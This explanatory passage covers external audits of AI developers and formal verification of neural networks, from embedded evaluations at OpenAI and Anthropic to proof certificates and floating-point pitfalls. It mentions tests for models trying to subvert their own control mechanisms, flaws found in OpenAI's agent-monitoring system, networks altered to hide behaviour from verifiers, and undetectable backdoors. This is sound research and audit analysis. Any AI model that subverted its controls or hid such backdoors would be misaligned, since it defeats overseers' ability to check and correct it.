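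| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | In 2027 it also plans to study how the results affect release decisions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines the behaviour it is looking for as attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. OpenAI sets out four claims for Apollo to assess:

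1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims are much closer to being testable than "our models are safe", but they need different evidence. Competent assessors could disagree about the second because it depends on what counts as a strong test. One confirmed attempt would refute the third, but proving it would require complete records of internal use.

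Apollo can examine selected models, including unreleased ones, and checkpoints (copies saved during training). It also gets relevant training data, test results and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. But access covers only the claims, models and periods the two sides agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It may not withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

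The redaction terms follow the same principle. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. Apollo calls this right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". Readers can then give less weight to a conclusion whose evidence was redacted, but they still can't check it.

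A stricter rule applies to staff conversations, and Apollo cannot publish information from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule could prevent one engineer's mistaken remark from becoming a public finding, but an accurate remark may also go unpublished if no documents support it.

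### Access to staff

Many critics thought OpenAI's terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report as carried by Boise State Public Radio, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it but is not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's voluntary action, but he too concluded that the agreements did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

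OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides can be right, since access to models does not guarantee access to people. Interviewing hand-picked staff may be enough to test the four agreed claims, but those staff are less likely to mention a problem that the company left out of the claims. Finding such problems is the main reason Von Arx gives for interviewing employees.

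OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October had already raised doubts about how freely staff could talk. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as adding: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Mikita Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared its intellectual property, and called the stated grounds a pretext in posts quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The third, Jasmine Wang,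 warned that remaining staff would now expect to lose their jobs for working closely with outside groups.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, denies that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and repeats the commitment to outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal about confidential information shared with an outside safety organisation, and that OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

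The company has not said publicly what the breach was, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, employees who are unsure what they are allowed to say will tell an auditor less, and the auditor will not know what they held back.

### First published results

Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, piloted an embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the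 public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions. Apollo's terms on redactions in November were better.

On 5 November, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic is developing its AI systems, and concluded that the pace had roughly doubled in a year. The analysis drew on test scores for unreleased models, other internal data and interviews with researchers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project began before METR's embedded team started work and is separate from it. He said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, but that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which he accepted makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions,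 saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help others go faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, and a second auditor could repeat the analysis only with similar access.

By late November, there appeared to be no published findings yet from the embedded team at Anthropic or from OpenAI's four agreements.

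### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor with excellent access may still have reasons to be lenient with the developer. The usual cautionary example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate each package. If an agency would not give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor, so strict agencies lost business at once. Lax agencies faced penalties only many years later, and those were too small to threaten them. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects the same from a market of AI auditors.

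Scholl is criticising a proposal by Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom. Under it, the government would set safety standards and license private verification organisations, and developers would choose among them in return for some protection from liability. California's SB 813 provides for similar organisations. Supporters can reply that a lax organisation would lose its licence, and that a damaged reputation would also hurt it, as when Enron's accountants, Arthur Andersen, lost their customers after Enron's fraud was exposed. Scholl answers that the rating agencies also had government certification, and that governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. Accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

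Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing whichever auditor suits them. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors better at their work. This is a serious problem for Fathom's proposal, which relies on that competition, but a much smaller one for a scheme that pays for better methods in some other way.

Auditors can also refuse money from the industry. METR takes none from Anthropic or other AI companies and is funded by donations, philanthropic grants and public funds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who may examine them, so even an unpaid evaluator depends on them and can lose future access.

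Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture shows how unsettled this is. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it benefits commercially when they trust the technology.

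Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The assessment may well make the models safer, but the public should not count it as an audit.

### What to fix in writing before work starts

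Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or falsify. METR has asked developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about access limits and redactions, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. A written agreement along these lines, for a pump or a frontier model, would settle the following points:

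1. The exact wording of each claim, and what result would count against it.
2. The versions of the model and surrounding software under audit, and how the auditor will confirm that they match what the developer uses or ships.
3. The access that each claim requires, including which computations the auditor may run on the weights and who supplies the computers.
4. What the developer may withhold, on what grounds, and who decides if the auditor disagrees.
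5. Which logs and other records the developer must preserve, and from what date.
6. Which employees may speak to the auditor, whether they may do so in private, and a written assurance that nobody will suffer for answering within the rules.
7. The categories of information that the developer may redact, a deadline for its review, and the auditor's right to say how redactions affect the conclusions.
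8. Whom the auditor may tell, and how quickly, on finding a danger that cannot wait for the report.
9. Which evidence a second auditor could later examine, who will store it and for how long.
10. Who pays, whether the auditor has other business with the developer, and who can end the work early. Payment must not depend on the result.
11. When the findings expire, which changes to the system end them sooner, and who has to announce such a change.

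## Checking a mathematical proof about a neural network

With the pump's network file, an auditor can try to prove the change limit instead of testing it. A verification tool is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification, which is the claim in formal terms:

$$\text{for every } x \in D:\quad f(x) \in P.$$

$D$ is the set of inputs the claim covers, and $P$ is the set of acceptable outputs. For the change limit, $D$ contains every pair of values between 0 and 1, and $P$ contains every number up to 1.5. An input in $D$ whose output falls outside $P$ is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute the claim.

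Most tools look for a counterexample to the claim. They report "sat", for satisfiable, if they find one and "unsat" if they prove that none exists, so the developer hopes for "unsat". They can also run out of time or stop without an answer, which leaves the claim unresolved.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Suppose the pump's network has only two neurons. Each applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The network computes

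$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

No real pump would use this network, because it only computes the gap between the two sensor values and never proposes a lower dose. But it is small enough to check by hand, and even at this size the simplest proof method fails on it.

That method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest values each quantity could take. Since both sensor values lie between 0 and 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output therefore lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The claim needs a bound of 1.5, so the method fails to prove it, although it is true. The first neuron outputs 1 only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and at that point the second neuron outputs 0. Interval bounds miss this because they treat the two neurons' outputs as independent, even though both depend on the same sensors.

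Splitting the problem by the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ brings the connection back:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second neuron outputs 0, so $y = x_1 - x_2 \le 1 - 0 = 1$.
- If $x_1 \le x_2$, the first neuron outputs 0, so $y = x_2 - x_1 \le 1 - 0 = 1$.

These cases cover every pair of sensor values. So $y$ never exceeds 1, and the change limit holds with a margin.

A neuron is undecided if its input can be positive for some sensor values and negative for others. With $k$ undecided neurons, there can be up to $2^k$ combinations of active and inactive neurons to check. The toy network has two undecided neurons and so four combinations, but the two can't both be active, and both are inactive only when the sensors agree. With 300 undecided neurons there could be about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations, so a tool has to rule out most of them many at a time.

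### Why no tool is fast on every network

A sound tool, as in the aviation rules, never reports a false property as true. A complete tool always reaches an answer if it has enough time. Interval bounds are sound, but they are incomplete because they could not verify the good network above. Checking every case is both sound and complete for ReLU networks, but it could take impractically long.

Theory suggests that no cleverer method will remove this problem altogether. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) credits Katz and colleagues with proving in 2017 that verifying such properties is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of computational problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, which means it also belongs to that family.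 Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists may be enormous.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for verification tools that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester based on logic puzzles. Manino generates a random logic formula with up to 100 true-or-false variables, then builds a network that can produce a certain output only if some assignment of those variables makes the formula true. A tool that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such formula. Manino knows the right answer to each problem in advance, which is rare in this field.

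### How the better tools work

The leading tools combine two ideas, bound propagation and branch-and-bound. Bound propagation passes a description of all possible values through the network, layer by layer. Interval bounds are its crudest form. A better form also records how each value depends on the inputs. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. Its output then never rises above a straight line:

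$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the toy network, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both neurons. The first neuron's output is at most $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$ and the second's is at most $(x_2 - x_1 + 1)/2$. When the tool adds these bounds, the sensor values cancel and leave $y \le 1$, which proves the claim without splitting.

On larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up until the bound is too loose. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem into parts, bounds each part, drops those it has proved and splits the rest again. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the input ranges for small problems and the neurons for larger ReLU networks. If the tool cuts both sensor ranges in half, even plain interval bounds give $y \le 1$ in all four quarters. But halving every input range of an image with 3,072 input values would produce $2^{3072}$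 pieces, so splitting neurons is usually better for images of that size.

The way a developer writes a network can also affect the result. If someone adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5)$ to the toy network and then subtracts it, the proposed changes stay the same, but the interval bound rises from 2 to 2.5. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built ReluSplitter, a program that makes networks harder to verify by rewriting them into equivalent ones. The best tool in the 2025 competition solved 78% of the resulting benchmark, and the next best solved 35%. An auditor who gets "unknown" could therefore ask whether the developer has a simpler version of the same network, but would need evidence that the two are equivalent.

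### Guarantees that hold only with a stated probability

For networks that are too large for these tools, an auditor can use a statistical method called randomized smoothing, which applies to classifiers. Suppose the pump had a second network that labelled a set of pressure readings "blocked" or "clear". The auditor adds random noise to the readings thousands of times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the majority label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning label comes up with probability at least $p > 1/2$, the majority label stays the same for all readings within a distance

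$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, the distance is about 0.13.

The formula is exact, but the auditor has to estimate $p$ from a sample. The guarantee therefore comes with a confidence level, say 99.9%, and an unlucky sample could lead the auditor to certify a distance that is too large. The guarantee also covers only the majority vote, so it does not apply if the pump runs the network once per reading, as most devices would.

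Some tools in the competition report statistical results alongside strict proofs. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, includes a method based on conformal prediction, which calibrates a bound on sampled inputs and gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples the inputs, searches near the extreme outputs and reports "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its own description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". An auditor who sees only "unsat" in an evidence package can't tell whether it means a proof was found, so the package has to include the tool's name, version and method.

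### What happened when the tools competed

The competition, VNN-COMP, is probably the best public evidence of how far an auditor can trust these tools. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark (a set of related problems) chooses its time limits, which can total at most six hours. In 2025, tools had 20 seconds per problem for a small sentence classifier and 100 seconds per problem for an image transformer. An auditor can let a tool run for a week, so the results understate what the tools can do on a single important claim.

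Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew, leaving seven ranked tools. They competed on 16 regular benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, and nine extended ones. A correct answer scored 10 points, no answer scored zero and a wrong answer lost 150. A tool could therefore be wrong once in every 16 answers and still finish with zero points rather than a negative score. That error rate would be far too high for a program that approves medical devices, though it may be fair in a competition between research programs.

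The organisers usually did not know the true answer. When tools disagreed, the tool that claimed a violation had to supply a counterexample. If running the counterexample through the network showed a real violation, that tool was judged correct. Otherwise, the claim of safety ("unsat") was accepted. This rule is sensible because a counterexample is easy to check. But if a counterexample existed and no tool found it, a false "unsat" counted as correct.

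In 2025, the number of wrong answers also depended heavily on how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples. They found 62 in the regular track when they required an exact violation, and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth for rounding. SobolBox gave 437 of the 495. On one benchmark with well-hidden counterexamples, the tool CORA declared 18 properties true, and all 18 answers counted as correct under the exact rule but wrong under the tolerant one.

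In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain how tolerances can make contradictory answers both count as correct. The claim that the toy network's output never exceeds 1 is true, but if the rules let an input miss its range by 0.0001, then $x_1 = 1.0001$ and $x_2 = 0$ count as a counterexample. For 2026, the organisers required inputs to lie exactly within their range and specified the software used to replay them. A counterexample whose output violated the claim only within a small tolerance still earned points, but could not overturn another tool's proof.

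| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked tools | 7 | 13 |
| Benchmarks, regular and extended | 16 and 9 | 24 and 6 |
| Problems in the regular track | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Solved by the winner | 2,575 (95%) | 3,164 (94%) |
| of which proofs | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| of which counterexamples | 1,082 | 1,182 |
| Wrong answers or missing counterexamples, all tools | 62 or 495 | 1,135 |

α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Agate, an unfinished tool, produced 955 of the 1,135 errors in 2026, and its author blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, had 94 errors. SuperSimple, which its author kept deliberately minimal, had 14, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck came second in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers recorded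 no wrong answers for it, which is impressive but not enough reason for an auditor to trust its code without reading it.

### Which networks are within reach

The winner's share of solved problems can be misleading because the benchmarks differ so much. The sentence classifier alone supplied 40% of the regular problems in 2025. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), appeared in an extended benchmark with 18 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. Some of these problems allowed only one pixel to change, while others allowed slight changes to all 150,528. On two image transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, the best tool solved 62.5% of the problems. This figure is lower partly because the proposers had removed problems that a simple method could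 prove, but transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

The pump's controller is the kind of network for which proofs work best. The closest comparison is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs. Some of the original proofs took days or never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems, and α,β-CROWN often took about eight seconds per problem. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and six of the seven tools solved all 62 problems about them.

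Training a network with verification in mind can make proofs easier but may reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include results for image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained this way. One network classified 84% of the original test images correctly, and for 66%, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 2 of its 255 brightness steps. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps classified 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%. Across six networks, 5% of the problems remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

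The largest transformer with a published result of this kind appears to be GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether the model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same when the input changes slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 text samples. But it relies on a safety multiplier chosen by experiment. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54%, and the paper raised the multiplier to 2.0, which eliminated the unsound results in its tests. This falls short of a strict proof, because an untested case could need a larger multiplier.

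Proving that the next token stays the same also doesn't prove a claim such as "this agent never deletes a patient's records", because a proof about one token would not cover a long run with tools. It is more practical to prove something about a small filter that works next to the language model. In the sentence-classifier benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network sorts the lists into two classes. One such network recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a human. Each proof covers a box in the space of these lists that contains reworded versions of one sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 claims and refuted the other 647, although the developers had trained the networks to resist such changes. A refutation may be harmless in practice, because the list of numbers that breaks the claim need not correspond to any sentence.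 A proof is also limited, because a new rewording may fall outside the box.

### Asking for a certificate

A developer who submits α,β-CROWN's "unsat" for the change limit is asking the auditor to trust a large program, and the competition results show that such programs are sometimes wrong. Checking the program itself is rarely realistic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a mature verification tool as a complex library for several platforms that would be "close to infeasible" to verify directly.

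Alternatively, the tool can produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate and much simpler program, the checker, can confirm. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that only the checker then has to be reliable. If a bug leads the tool to a false conclusion, a correct checker will reject any certificate it produces for that conclusion. This holds whether a famous laboratory or an AI assistant wrote the tool.

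Certificates for ReLU networks often rest on the Farkas lemma, a nineteenth-century idea about linear inequalities. A system $Ax \le b$ has no solution exactly when someone can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them up to get an impossible statement, such as $0 \le -1$. In the toy network's first case, where $x_1 \ge x_2$, a counterexample to the change limit would have to satisfy all of these:

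$$x_1 \le 1, \qquad -x_2 \le 0, \qquad -x_1 + x_2 < -1.5.$$

Adding the three inequalities gives $0 < -0.5$, so no counterexample exists in this case. The second case works the same way with $x_1$ and $x_2$ exchanged. The certificate is a tree with one split and two branches, each with the multipliers 1, 1 and 1. A checker only has to confirm that the branches cover every input, that the inequalities follow from the network and the claim, and that the sums are right.

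The verification tool Marabou produces proofs that follow this pattern, but with much larger trees. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* describes how the checker goes through the tree and combines inequalities without division. If the arithmetic fails in one branch, the checker warns the user. The claim may still be true, since sometimes only the proof is flawed, and another solver may be able to prove that branch. An auditor should therefore treat a rejected proof as missing evidence, not as a refutation.

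Proof size is the main practical obstacle. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, call such proofs "extremely large" and remove facts that the tool derived but the proof does not need. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but the original verification took 7% to 20% longer. The extra time is worthwhile for an audit because the developer runs the tool once, while several auditors may check the proof.

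Individual steps of a proof can be very short. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a contradiction in $d$ dimensions never needs more than $d + 1$ of the inequalities. The toy network has two inputs, so the limit is three, which is how many its certificate uses per branch. The bound applies to each contradiction separately, so a proof with millions of branches can still be huge.

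### Who checks the checker

Marabou's own checker can catch many mistakes, but it is part of the same software as the tool and uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds. An auditor who relies on it must still trust the same developers and allow for rounding errors. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) addresses both problems with a checker that computes with exact numbers and is written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This checker runs more slowly than Marabou's, and the proof of its correctness was unfinished when the paper was published. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports that this line of work has since led to the first certified checker for neural networks, meaning one with a mathematical proof of its own correctness.

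Most developers cannot simply switch to such a checker, because it only reads proofs in the form that Marabou writes. VNN-COMP does not require certificates, although Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal. Statistical tools are further behind, because certifying their results would first require formal libraries for probability theory, as *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* notes. An auditor who insists on a certificate may therefore have to accept a slower tool, which seems reasonable for a controller as small as the pump's.

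A certificate also suits an offline, reproducible and non-interactive audit, although the auditor needs the network's weights to check it. A zero-knowledge proof can keep the weights hidden, but on its own it proves only that someone carried out a computation, which doesn't establish that the network is safe.

For a claim like the change limit, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Write the specification from the agreed claim, including the input ranges and units, and compare it with the developer's version.
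2. If a tool reports a violation, run the counterexample through the network. If the output breaks the limit, the claim is false and no further proof work is needed.
3. If a tool reports that the claim holds, ask for the certificate as well as the verdict.
4. Run a checker obtained independently of the developer, preferably one with exact arithmetic and a proof of its own correctness. Make sure it takes the network from the submitted file and the claim from the auditor's specification, because a valid certificate for a different network proves nothing about this one.
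5. If the tool cannot produce certificates, run at least one other tool that a different team built, try both on problems with known answers, and search separately for counterexamples. Agreement makes the claim more credible, but the report should call this a tool result and not a checked proof.
6. Record a timeout or "unknown" as unproven, with the time allowed. The developer can supply a better proof later, but the auditor shouldn't count the claim as met in the meantime.
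7. Put the specification, certificate, checker, software versions and output into the evidence package, so that a second auditor can repeat the check.

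## Establishing what a proof leaves uncovered

If the certificate for the pump's change limit passes an independent checker, the auditor knows that the exact result of the formula in the network file is at most 1.5 for all sensor values between 0 and 1. A patient can still be harmed, because the limit may be the wrong one, the sensor readings may be false, or the pump's processor may compute something other than the formula. Checking the proof again will not reveal any of these problems.

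### What the specification leaves out

Most published proofs about image classifiers concern local robustness. The tool starts from a test image $x^*$ and tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image in the set

$$D_\epsilon(x^*) = \{x : \lVert x - x^* \rVert \le \epsilon\},$$

which contains the images that differ from $x^*$ by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, such as 2 of 255 brightness steps per pixel.

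A car maker might present thousands of these proofs as evidence that its camera system recognises pedestrians. But if a pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along the edge of her coat may change by 100 steps, which the proof about the original image doesn't cover. The proof also doesn't show that the label is right. If the network mistakes a pedestrian in a test photograph for a lamp post, a tool may well be able to prove that the network makes the same mistake on every nearly identical photograph.

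To prove that a system recognises pedestrians, someone would have to define which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian, and nobody can. An auditor can therefore report that the system's labels are stable near 5,000 stated images, but any broader claim needs other evidence, mainly tests on new images.

Language models are harder still. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider the requirement that an AI system never take an action that could plausibly harm a human. A formal version would need to define harm and causation. They cite theoretical proposals for both but accept that neither is easy to formalise in general.

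Narrower definitions for one setting are more realistic. A hospital could forbid its agent from issuing any command that deletes a patient record, and a short program could enforce that. The agent could still overwrite a patient's recorded allergies with false ones, or advise a nurse to double a dose. The hospital can add a rule against overwriting, but it would need a formal definition of bad medical advice to rule out the bad advice.

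### When the sensors are wrong

The change limit relates the network's inputs to its output. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people usually care about outcomes, and that a claim about outcomes needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave.

The two-neuron network from the hand proof proposes a change equal to the gap between the two sensor values. Suppose both true values are 0.4, but the second sensor is stuck at 0.9. The network proposes an increase of 0.5 units every ten minutes, although the true gap is zero. Each proposal is far below 1.5, and both readings lie in the range that the proof covers, so the proof still holds. If the pump starts from zero and the guard does nothing, the first six doses add up to 10.5 units.

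A developer can reduce this risk by fitting spare sensors. If each of two sensors fails on at most one day in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same day at most once in a million days. The calculation is sound, but independence is an assumption about the hardware. Two sensors from the same faulty batch, or on the same power supply, may well fail together. An auditor has to look for evidence of independence in test records and wiring diagrams.

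### The order of additions

A proof about a neural network usually treats its numbers as exact. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, so from $2^{53}$ (about nine quadrillion) upwards it can no longer represent every whole number. It has no way to store $2^{53} + 1$. With rounding down, or with the usual rounding to the nearest number, the computer gets

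$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

In exact arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 1 whatever the order of the operations. On a computer, the result can depend on that order, which can change with the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs the program handles at once. The result also depends on precision. Evaluated from left to right, the expression gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

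Researchers knew before the recent work on deployed networks that rounding errors can make a verification result wrong. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) ran the verification tool MIPVerify on ordinary image classifiers they had trained and not tampered with. For each of five ways of computing the same network, they found images that changed the label even though the tool had ruled them out. The images lay very close to the boundary between two labels, where a tiny rounding error can decide the result.

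Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A tool is theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact formula, and practically sound if it bounds whatever the deployed network may output. They prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness. Interval bounds contain the device's result if they follow its order of additions, precision and rounding. If the device may add in any order, its result falls outside the bounds for some inputs. Sorting the numbers by size first doesn't solve this, and they conjecture that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general.

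To test existing tools, researchers altered a classifier for handwritten digits to create networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under particular arithmetic conditions. The altered networks labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly under ordinary conditions and 0.11% when the hidden behaviour appeared. One network, running on a graphics processor, failed when it received images one at a time but worked normally when it received ten at once.

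They then ran eight tools in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. The tools were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A practically sound tool would have certified none of the images.

| Condition that brought out the hidden behaviour | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| A different numerical precision | 0 of 10 |
| A different order of additions, easiest version | 10 of 10 |
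| A different order of additions, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| A different order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

None of the tools was sound in practice. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder version to luck, since those tools have no theoretical guarantee either. The hardest version is weaker evidence of a practical danger, because its hidden behaviour appeared in none of the eight computing environments they tried. The precision result is more worrying, since a developer may easily verify a network in one precision and deploy it in another.

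A certificate checker with exact arithmetic won't help, because it still confirms a statement about the exact formula, while the pump computes an approximation.

For a small controller, an auditor can often close this gap with a margin. When a computer adds $n$ numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in double precision, with rounding to nearest, a standard estimate limits the error, whatever the order, to about

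$$(n-1)\cdot 2^{-53} \cdot \sum_i |a_i|.$$

For 300 numbers no larger than 10, the estimated error is about one ten-billionth. The two-neuron network's output never exceeds 1 in exact arithmetic, so an error of that size can't push it past 1.5. In the example with $2^{53}$, the same estimate gives about 4, which is a clear warning. For a real network, an auditor has to calculate the error layer by layer, and very large weights will make the bound useless. But a pump controller has no obvious need for weights in the quadrillions, and an auditor who finds any should ask why they are there.

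Szász and colleagues offer no tool that is sound in practice. They expect such a tool to need strong assumptions about the device, such as a fixed order of operations. The pump can meet that condition if it runs one compiled program on one type of chip, but a language model running on a changing set of servers usually can't. Fixed-point arithmetic, which uses scaled whole numbers, is another option because its rounding errors are easier to bound. In either case, the evidence package has to include the compiled program and its numerical settings as well as the weights.

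### Flaws that inspection may be unable to reveal

Access to the weights helps an auditor search for failures, but it may not be enough to find one that the developer has hidden. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company could deliver a model that passes the bank's accuracy tests but approves any application that someone with secret knowledge has slightly changed.

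Two results hold under standard cryptographic assumptions. First, any model can contain a hidden flaw that an auditor who can only send queries can't find in a feasible amount of time. Second, in certain simple kinds of network, the flaw can stay hidden even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. The second result doesn't establish that anyone could hide a flaw this well in a modern language model, but it does show that, in general, inspecting a model from an untrusted source and finding no flaw doesn't prove that the model has none.

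Where the theorem applies, a fast and sound tool for proving robustness can almost never certify even the undoctored version of a classifier. A sound tool never certifies the doctored version, because that version isn't robust. If a fast, sound tool regularly certified the undoctored version, an auditor could tell the two apart by running it, which the theorem rules out.

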